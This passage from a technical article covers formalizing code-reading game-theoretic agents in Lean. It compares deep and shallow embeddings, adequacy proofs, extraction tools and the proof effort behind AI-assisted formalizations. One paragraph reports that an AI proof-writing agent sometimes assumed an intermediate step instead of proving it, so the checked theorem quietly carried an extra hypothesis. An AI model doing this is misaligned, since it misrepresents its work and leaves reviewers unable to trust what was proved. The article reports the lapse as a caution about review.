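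In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) describe a way to avoid much of this work. Their Lean library, Foundation, is the one Duclaux and colleagues built S on. A direct proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would require working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean, which they consider hardly practical. Instead, they use ordinary Lean tactics to show that a sentence is true in every model, then conclude from Gödel's completeness theorem that a derivation exists, without writing one.

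With the same method, they avoid writing out most formulas. To use a property inside arithmetic, they only have to show that some formula of suitable complexity defines it, and Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, does this almost automatically. They still need an explicit formula for the statement that the theory is consistent, because the second incompleteness theorem is about that formula.

### Variables

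Replacing *x* with *y* in "some number *y* differs from *x*" gives "some number *y* differs from *y*", which is false. The substituted *y* has been confused with the *y* that "some number *y*" introduces. Lean prevents this in its own functions and statements. Someone who deeply embeds a language with such variables must define a substitution that avoids the problem, then prove facts about it, such as when two substitutions can be done in either order.

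Paulson reports that Russell O'Connor, working in Coq, needed a 1,900-line induction to prove three such facts together. Paulson's own proofs of such facts take two steps, because an Isabelle package handles variable renaming. Saitou and Noguchi separate free and bound variables in the type itself. A formula of type `Semiformula L ξ n` has free variables from the type `ξ` and up to `n` further variables that an enclosing "for all" or "there exists" can bind.

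An agent language can avoid most of this. Mathlib's codes have no variables, and the programs of Duclaux and colleagues have only `self` and `opp`. The sentences the agents try to prove still contain variables, because little of arithmetic can be stated without "for all" and "there exists".

### Formalizations before AI

Carneiro's formalization of computability theory gives a rough idea of how much effort syntax takes by itself. Its four files total 3,340 lines and cover the universal program, the fixed-point theorems, Rice's theorem and the halting problem. Of these lines, 1,338 are about primitive recursive functions and 918 are about codes and their evaluator. Carneiro notes that the file on primitive recursive functions consists mostly of theorems that make later computability proofs easier. Carneiro also says that an Isabelle formalization by Jian Xu, Xingyuan Zhang and Christian Urban,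 which starts from Turing machines, is much longer, but warns against comparing the two directly.

Formalizing what a theory can prove about itself takes more effort. By Paulson's figures, Natarajan Shankar's 1986 proof of the first incompleteness theorem has about 20,000 lines, O'Connor's has 47,000 and John Harrison's has 4,400. Paulson proved both incompleteness theorems in under 12,400 lines over several months. The companion paper *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021) says the proofs were difficult "chiefly because of their sheer size". The longest formalization of the first theorem is more than ten times as long as the shortest, so line counts depend as much on the tools and the style as on the theorem.

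In September 2024, Saitou and Noguchi finished proving both incompleteness theorems in Lean for theories of arithmetic. Paulson had used finite sets instead, partly to avoid developing number theory inside the embedded logic. In April 2025, Saitou and Noguchi added Robert Solovay's theorem that provability logic, which agents like FairBot rely on, exactly captures how provability behaves in arithmetic. Up to that point, their proofs of these theorems contained no AI-generated code.

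### The 159,000 lines of Duclaux and colleagues

The formalization by Duclaux and colleagues provides the best measurement so far of proof effort for agents with bounded proof search. It has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, not counting Foundation. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the source. The work took about two months, with commits on 23 days.

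| Part of the work | Days with commits | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| S, program codes, evaluator and a conditional bounded Löb theorem | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof that S can verify its own bounded proofs | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches between twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about their opponents | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reorganization, reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

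Representing agents as syntax accounts for only a small part of the formalization. The first row includes the program codes and the evaluator, but also the logic, the length of proofs and the self-reference needed for Löb's theorem. Even if all 23,000 lines in that row were for representing syntax, they would be about 14% of the total.

Sixty percent of the lines prove one property of S, a polynomial bound on the length of the proof S needs to show that another proof exists. The cooperation of two DupocBots depends on this bound, and S must also be able to prove it. Foundation already contains the version without lengths, which is a standard property of provability. Adding the lengths probably took so much work because the completeness theorem doesn't bound the length of a derivation. One has to describe how S would check each kind of step in a proof and count the symbols this takes.

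Duclaux and colleagues first assumed that S has this property and proved the bounded Löb theorem and the cooperation of two DupocBots, which took four days and 23,000 lines. Removing the assumption took another five days and 96,000 lines. A researcher willing to state such an assumption openly can therefore get a machine-checked theorem with much less effort.

On paper, the outcomes of DupocBot's matches against DefectBot and CupodBot can be proved without the laborious parts, Löb's theorem and estimates of proof length.

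Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on how long a proof of a failed search must be. The outcomes take 20,000 lines, or roughly 250 per pair, which shows how much a new program can reuse once S exists.

The earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, tested how far such proofs can be automated. People had already written proofs of all 45 outcomes, and an AI pipeline that starts from plain-language descriptions of strategies reproved 40 of them (89%) without help. This is encouraging for someone who wants to add a similar program to the library, but it is less informative about new games, because all these theorems were known to follow from the library's existing results.

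### Comparison with native games

Much game theory doesn't need source code. *Game Theory in Lean4* contains theorems about Nash equilibria, repeated games, auctions and other topics, with players whose strategies are ordinary mathematical objects. Its examples include a proof that mutual defection is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs appear in a separate, optional package about how hard it is to compute equilibria. The theorems in that package are about algorithms, so it has to encode payoff tables as data and construct machines that run in polynomial time. Because the package is separate, people who study only equilibria don't need these encodings or the extra libraries they require.

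A native model can also assume something that an agent would otherwise have to prove. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, formalizes a mechanism for agents that cannot read each other's code. Each agent declares its action through a wrapper that makes the declaration binding. The games are stag hunts, in which mutual cooperation is best for everyone but cooperating alone is worse than defecting. Ondras proves that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection, and sometimes better. The proof assumes a truthful oracle in place of DupocBot's proof search, so it needs no proof system like S. However, the model does not show whether an agent could establish for itself that another will cooperate.

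Formalizing native models isn't always cheap, however. In *ECONCSLIB*, Garg (2026) used AI to formalize research papers on economics and computation in Lean. Garg wrote no Lean, but watched the AI agent and stepped in when it got stuck. One paper took slightly less than a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription. At the provider's rates for individual use, the project's tokens up to early June 2026 would have cost about $16,000, or roughly $900 for each of the 13 papers then in the public repository and the five or so in progress.

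The length of these formalizations varies widely. Formalizing a classic paper on stable marriages took 388 lines, with most of the work in a shared library of 3,418 lines. Formalizing a paper on pricing for ride-hailing drivers took 142,131 lines, nearly as many as the whole project of Duclaux and colleagues, although the paper involves no agents that read source code. Garg attributes much of that length to continuous probability. The difference in length between a deep and a shallow project therefore doesn't show how much work the encoding adds, because the theorems and the libraries available for them also differ. The breakdown within the project of Duclaux and colleagues is better evidence, since the same people and the same kind of AI model produced all its parts.

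### What people still have to read

AI has made long proofs much easier to write, but people still have to read the definitions and theorem statements to know what was proved. Garg calls this step the key bottleneck. Across the 11 papers that Garg lists as fully formalized, people had reviewed 10 of 203 definitions and theorem statements. A second AI system compared nearly all of them with the originals and usually found a match, but Garg notes that it may miss the same errors as the system that wrote them. The AI agent writing the proofs also sometimes assumed an intermediate step instead of proving it. Lean accepts such a theorem because the assumption is part of its statement, so only someone who reads the statement will notice.

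For agents written as codes, there is more to read. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions on which all their results rest, in addition to the Foundation library:

| Definition | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | the symbols and axioms of S |
| Proof length | how to count the symbols in a proof |
| Box | the formula for "has a proof of at most *k* symbols" |
| Program codes | the number that stands for each program |
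| Names of programs | the expression that refers to a program in a sentence of S |
| Names of formulas | the expression that refers to a formula inside a box |
| Templates | the form of a hypothesis before the players are filled in |
| Guard | the exact sentence that a search tries to prove |
| Substitution | how a simulated program refers to the players of the match |
| Evaluator | which action a program plays |

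By comparison, the native version of Newcomb's problem needs only a payoff table and a one-line function. Most of the ten definitions concern how S refers to programs and proofs, so they are also part of the work that provability requires. Duclaux and colleagues restate all ten in one file as a starting point for readers. They also state every theorem about a match in a fixed pattern, which the software enforces, so a reader who understands the pattern doesn't have to study 78 differently worded statements.

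A small mistake in one of these definitions can change what a program does. Suppose someone swapped the two players in the guard, so that DupocBot searched for a proof that it cooperates with its opponent instead of a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and make the statement true. By the bounded Löb theorem, the proof exists for any opponent once the budget is large enough. This DupocBot would therefore cooperate even with DefectBot, and Lean would accept a correct proof of that outcome.

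Someone would probably discover the mistake when trying to prove that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, since this would now be false. Proving simple facts that are already known is therefore a useful test of the definitions, although an error that changes none of those facts would go undetected.

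## Joining a code to a native function

A single record can hold both a code and a native function, together with a proof that they agree. Opponents then read the code, while proofs about the agent's behaviour use the function. The forum user of 2022 sketched something close to this, a record with a function `play` and a field `source`. According to a comment, `source` should be the source code of `play`, but nothing in the record enforced this.

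### A record with an adequacy proof

The reply that recommended codes and a decoding function added that the codes don't have to cover the whole language of the proof assistant, because bots need only a few basic operations. Three are enough for CliqueBot:

```lean
deriving instance DecidableEq for Action

inductive BotCode where
  | always : Action → BotCode
  | ifSelf : BotCode → BotCode → BotCode            -- is the opponent's code mine?
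  | ifCode : BotCode → BotCode → BotCode → BotCode  -- is it the code c?
  deriving DecidableEq

def decode (me : BotCode) : BotCode → BotCode → Action
  | .always a,     _   => a
  | .ifSelf p q,   opp => if opp = me then decode me p opp else decode me q opp
  | .ifCode c p q, opp => if opp = c  then decode me p opp else decode me q opp

structure Player where
  code     : BotCode
  play     : BotCode → Action
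  adequate : ∀ opp, decode code code opp = play opp
```

The field `adequate` is an adequacy theorem, a proof that the code and the native function give the same output on every input. Lean accepts a `Player` only if its author supplies this proof. Here are two players with the same native function:

```lean
def cliqueCode : BotCode := .ifSelf (.always .C) (.always .D)
def cliquePlay (opp : BotCode) : Action := if opp = cliqueCode then .C else .D

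def clique : Player := ⟨cliqueCode, cliquePlay, fun _ => rfl⟩
def twin : Player :=
  ⟨.ifCode cliqueCode (.always .C) (.always .D), cliquePlay, fun _ => rfl⟩
```

`clique` compares the opponent's code with its own, while `twin` compares it with the code of `clique`. Both cooperate with `clique` and defect against every other opponent.

Theorems about what a player does transfer from the function to the code:

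```lean
theorem transfer (a b : Player) (h : ∀ opp, a.play opp = b.play opp)
    (opp : BotCode) : decode a.code a.code opp = decode b.code b.code opp := by
  rw [a.adequate, b.adequate, h]
```

Theorems about how others respond to a player don't transfer, because the others read its code:

```lean
def game (a b : Player) : Action × Action := (a.play b.code, b.play a.code)

example : game clique clique = (Action.C, Action.C) := by
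  simp [game, clique, cliquePlay]
example : game clique twin = (Action.D, Action.C) := by
  simp [game, clique, twin, cliquePlay, cliqueCode]
```

Replacing the second `clique` with `twin` leaves the second player's function unchanged, but the first player stops cooperating. Theorems about a program's size or running time don't transfer either.

Without the field `adequate`, a player that always defects could submit CliqueBot's code, the same loophole as in the 2022 answer that used Lean declarations. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general theorem about such cases, in a model where programs may have only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that takes any desired action but looks the same to the opponent. Then the outcomes from which neither side gains by switching programs are exactly those of the game without source code. In the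 Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The adequacy proof therefore makes stable cooperation between code-reading players possible in this model.

The proof doesn't guarantee that someone wrote `play` from the code. An author could pair a slow native function with a short, fast code, as long as their outputs agree. The field `code` therefore counts, by definition, as the agent's source code. It also determines the rest of the record. If two players have the same code, their functions have equal outputs and so are equal by `funext`, and their proofs are equal because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. `play` therefore adds no information, but it is often much easier to reason about than `decode` applied to a large tree.

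### When decoding does not terminate

`decode` terminates because each recursive call is on a smaller tree. This fails if a bot can simulate its opponent, whose tree may be larger. For such cases, the forum reply advised replacing the function from `A` to `B` with a relation of type `A → B → Prop`, which holds between an input and its output. Here it is for a language with constant bots and a bot that copies its opponent:

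```lean
inductive SimCode where
  | always : Action → SimCode
  | copy   : SimCode               -- do what the opponent does against me

inductive Plays : SimCode → SimCode → Action → Prop where
  | always (a : Action) (opp : SimCode) : Plays (.always a) opp a
  | copy (a : Action) (opp : SimCode) : Plays opp .copy a → Plays .copy opp a
```

`Plays p q a` means that `p` plays `a` against `q`. Lean doesn't require a relation to provide an output for every input, so two copiers can face each other without making the definition invalid. Because the relation is an inductive type, proofs can use induction on the steps of a run:

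```lean
theorem no_result (p q : SimCode) (a : Action) (h : Plays p q a) :
    p = .copy → q ≠ .copy := by
  induction h with
  | always a opp => intro hp; cases hp
  | copy a opp _ ih => intro _ hq; exact ih hq rfl

example : ¬ ∃ play : SimCode → Action, ∀ opp, Plays .copy opp (play opp) :=
  fun ⟨_, h⟩ => no_result _ _ _ (h .copy) rfl rfl
```

By the theorem, two copiers never settle on an action, so no native function can complete a record for the copier, since the function would have to return an action even against another copier. With a relation, then, an adequacy proof also proves termination. A relation can also allow several outputs for one input, which suits bots that may choose freely between actions. If each bot should have only one possible action, that requires a separate proof.

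### Producing codes automatically

For `clique`, the adequacy proof is a single `rfl`. In a language without built-in tests for codes, writing the program and proving it correct takes much longer. Forster and Kunze (2019), in *A certifying extraction with time bounds from Coq to call-by-value λ-calculus*, automated both steps. Their target language, L, has only variables, functions and applications. To obtain a program in L for the Boolean function "or", a user writes this in Coq:

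```coq
Instance term_orb : computable orb.
Proof. extract. Qed.
```

A Coq plugin reads the syntax tree of `orb` and translates it into L. Tactics then prove that the translation is correct. `computable` is a record much like `Player`, with a program in L and a proof that the program computes the given function. In L, "true" is a function that returns the first of its two arguments, and "false" returns the second. The program for `orb` (boolean "or") takes *x* and *y* and applies *x* to "true" and *y*. The result is "true" if *x* is true and *y* otherwise.

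The proof uses a definition that follows the type of the function. A program computes a piece of data if the program is the encoding of that data. It computes a function *f* if, given any program that computes an input *a*, it produces a program that computes *f*(*a*). Forster and Kunze call the extraction certifying because each result comes with its own proof. Nobody has proved that the plugin works for every function it should handle, but Coq checks each proof.

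The class `computableTime` adds a bound on the number of steps, where one step substitutes an argument into a function. The tactics derive inequalities that the bound must satisfy, and the user finds a bound that does. The program for "or" takes one step when it receives *x* and three more when it receives *y*. Applying *f* to every element of a list takes at most 7 steps, plus 11 steps for each element and the steps that *f* takes on it. A bound below a million would prove that the predictor that runs an agent for at most a million steps gets its answer. Proving that an agent is too slow would require a lower bound, which the class doesn't provide.

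These time bounds don't conflict with function extensionality, because they apply to the program in L. Forster and Kunze prove that if a program computes *f* within some bound, it also computes every function with the same outputs within that bound. An author could therefore pair the native worrier, which searches for a proof of 0 = 1 before cooperating, with the fast program for CooperateBot. Forster and Kunze's plugin can't translate operations on vectors, whose types include their length, so they extract the corresponding operations on lists and use the theorem to reuse those programs for vectors.

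The plugin has other limits too:

- It handles functions with simple types, which may have type parameters, but not dependent types, in which a type can mention a value.
- The user must first extract every function that a definition calls.
- A function passed to another function needs a name of its own. For example, a user who wants to add *y* to every element of a list must define and extract "add *y*" first.

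An agent that takes codes as input can satisfy these conditions, because the programs of L form a simple type. Forster and Kunze extracted a simple interpreter for L, which an agent could use to simulate its opponent. They gave no time bound because the interpreter needs a number of steps exponential in its fuel. CliqueBot would also need a recursion theorem, because extraction provides only a program for its rule, which takes `me` as an argument.

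No equivalent for Lean has been found as of December 2026. Palalansoukî (2023), in *Automating proofs for computability*, asked why Mathlib had no automation for proving functions computable, and was told that nobody was working on that part of the library. Such automation would prove only that a code exists, through `exists_code`, and would give no time bound.

Two recent Lean projects address related problems. *Semantics-Preserving Compilers via Operadic Algebras and Factorization Algebras* (2026) describes a compiler that translates in both directions between Lean and part of C++. The user rewrites a native function using the types the compiler supports, proves that the two versions agree, and compiles the rewritten one. This worked for the polynomial multiplication in the encryption standard ML-KEM, and the C++ version ran about six times as fast as the Lean one. But the compiler supports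 only Booleans and integers of limited size, so it can't handle an agent that reads syntax trees of any size. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) brings a verified C compiler to Lean. It could help someone study agents written in C, but it starts from C code and doesn't produce codes for native Lean functions.

### One theorem for a whole language

The adequacy proof in a `Player` covers one agent, but a single theorem can cover every program in a language if each construct of the language has a native counterpart. Benzmüller proves such theorems, called faithfulness theorems, for one deep and two shallow embeddings of the same modal logic in Isabelle/HOL.

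A model of this logic consists of a set of possible worlds *W*, a relation *R* that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and a valuation *V* that specifies which basic statements hold in which worlds. In the deep embedding, a formula is a tree, and an evaluator determines whether it is true in a given model at a given world. In the "maximal" shallow embedding, a formula is a native function of *W*, *R*, *V* and the world. In the "minimal" one, it is a function of the world alone, and *R* and *V* are fixed constants.

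A translation function turns each tree into a native function by replacing every connective with its native counterpart. In the maximal version, a tree is true in a model at a world exactly when its translation is. The theorem for the minimal version covers only the one model that the constants describe. Isabelle proved both theorems automatically by induction on the tree. Benzmüller had designed the three embeddings for this purpose, with shared types for worlds and basic statements.

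Once the embeddings are linked, one can study a formula's syntax in the deep version and prove theorems in whichever version makes the proof easiest. In a set of 38 true statements, Isabelle's automated provers found proofs for 36 in the minimal version, 34 in the maximal version and 32 in the deep one. They found no proofs in the deep version for the examples about Löb's axiom, which expresses Löb's theorem in modal logic. The set is small and the logic simple, so we can infer little from these results about how large the difference would be for agents.

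The method also works for `BotCode`. The function `decode` passes `me` down the tree unchanged, just as the modal evaluator passes down *W*, *R* and *V*. A maximal shallow bot is therefore a function of `me` and `opp`, while a minimal one treats `me` as a constant and is correct for only one player. The theorem `plug_eq_valueAs`, which showed that substitution in a world's tree agrees with reinterpreting its agent leaves, has the same form and an equally short proof.

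A shallow embedding of a modal formula doesn't need syntax trees, because whether the formula is true depends only on when its parts are true. But a bot that compares its opponent's code with another code needs syntax trees as input, even if the bot itself is shallowly embedded as a native function.

Proof search is harder to translate because hypotheses with a proof budget must remain trees. Translating them into Lean propositions, their obvious native counterpart, would turn all true hypotheses into the same proposition, since Lean's axiom of propositional extensionality makes equivalent propositions equal. DupocBot could then no longer treat CooperateBot and the worrier differently. Agents such as FairBot, which ignore proof length, fit the method much better. They are modal formulas, and the numbered stages that determine their actions can serve as possible worlds.

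### Trees attached to native functions

Prinz, Kavvos and Lampropoulos (2022), in *Deeper Shallow Embeddings*, propose a form between shallow and deep. They keep the native function and attach a tree that records how to build it from the constructs of a chosen language. The tree's type mentions the function, so it can't belong to a function with different outputs. For the toy arithmetic language, this looks as follows in Lean:

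```lean
inductive Built : (Nat → Nat) → Type where
  | input : Built (fun n => n)
  | const (k : Nat) : Built (fun _ => k)
  | plus  {f g : Nat → Nat} : Built f → Built g → Built (fun n => f n + g n)
  | times {f g : Nat → Nat} : Built f → Built g → Built (fun n => f n * g n)

def viaSum  : Built sumFn  := .plus .input .input
def viaProd : Built prodFn := .times (.const 2) .input
```

Prinz and colleagues use Agda to embed a language with dependent types. Each tree is a typing derivation, a record of the rules that give a term its type. A fully deep embedding of such a language is laborious because it requires repeated proofs that two types are equal. If the types stay native, Agda does much of this work. The trees still allow operations that native functions don't. Prinz and colleagues use them to translate programs into JavaScript, to store variable names, and to restrict a language to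 programs that use each variable at most once.

`sumFn` equals `prodFn` by `funext`, so `Built sumFn` and `Built prodFn` are the same type. That type contains both trees, and an inspector that receives a tree can distinguish the two.

Function extensionality can help here. Prinz and colleagues wanted to simplify programs by substituting arguments into functions, which requires recognizing a function inside a larger tree. Agda's native types don't provide enough information for this, so the researchers introduced codes for types and added function extensionality as an axiom. Lean would not need the added axiom because function extensionality is a theorem there.

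The attached tree also leads to ordinary syntax. One function translates every such tree, and one theorem proves the result adequate:

```lean
def toExpr {f : Nat → Nat} : Built f → Expr
  | .input     => .input
  | .const k   => .const k
  | .plus a b  => .plus (toExpr a) (toExpr b)
  | .times a b => .times (toExpr a) (toExpr b)

theorem toExpr_adequate {f : Nat → Nat} (d : Built f) (n : Nat) :
    eval (toExpr d) n = f n := by
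  induction d <;> simp_all [toExpr, eval]
```

*Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an extraction method for F*, another proof-oriented language. A metaprogram reads a native program and builds its typing derivation. F* checks that the derivation belongs to that program, much as Lean checks `viaSum` against `sumFn`. An ordinary F* function then produces the syntax, and a single proof covers this step for all programs. With Forster and Kunze's plugin, Coq checks a separate correctness proof for every function.

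Andrici and colleagues' main example is a wrapper around an untrusted AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent work on it and checks the new contents. They prove that the wrapper's guarantee still holds after extraction when it is linked to any agent that is a well-typed program in the target language. The method doesn't yet handle F*'s own recursive functions or dependent types. They suggest it could also work in Lean, but they haven't tried it.

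Such trees can't entirely replace codes for agents that read each other. The type of trees would have to mention functions that take those same trees as input, and Lean doesn't allow an inductive type to refer to itself in this way. An author can first define a plain type such as `BotCode` for the inputs and then attach trees to native functions on that type.

### The lightest encoding for each claim

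An author can add a code and an adequacy proof to a native function later, so it makes sense to start with the lightest encoding that can state the claim. For some claims, the lightest encoding depends on details. Newcomb's problem moves from the second row of this table to the fifth if the predictor has limited time, and the encoding for proof-based cooperation depends on whether proof length matters.

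| Claim | Lightest encoding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is a best response to a fixed policy | Native function | The policy doesn't read the agent's code, so only the agent's outputs affect the payoff |
| One-boxing pays 1,000,000 dollars in Newcomb's problem | Native function | An unlimited predictor needs only the agent's choice |
| Exact copies cooperate, and CliqueBot rejects a rewritten copy | Codes with an equality test and an evaluator | Native functions with the same outputs are equal |
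| Agents cooperate because they find proofs about each other | Modal formulas if proofs can have any length; otherwise codes for programs, statements and proofs | Agents need statements they can search for, and a budget also requires a measure of proof length |
| An agent answers within a million steps | Code with an evaluator that counts steps | Programs with equal outputs can have different running times |
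| The agent would have got ten dollars by taking the ten | Native world with a slot for the agent; a syntax tree if the slots must come from the world's text | The payoff alone doesn't show where the world depends on the agent |
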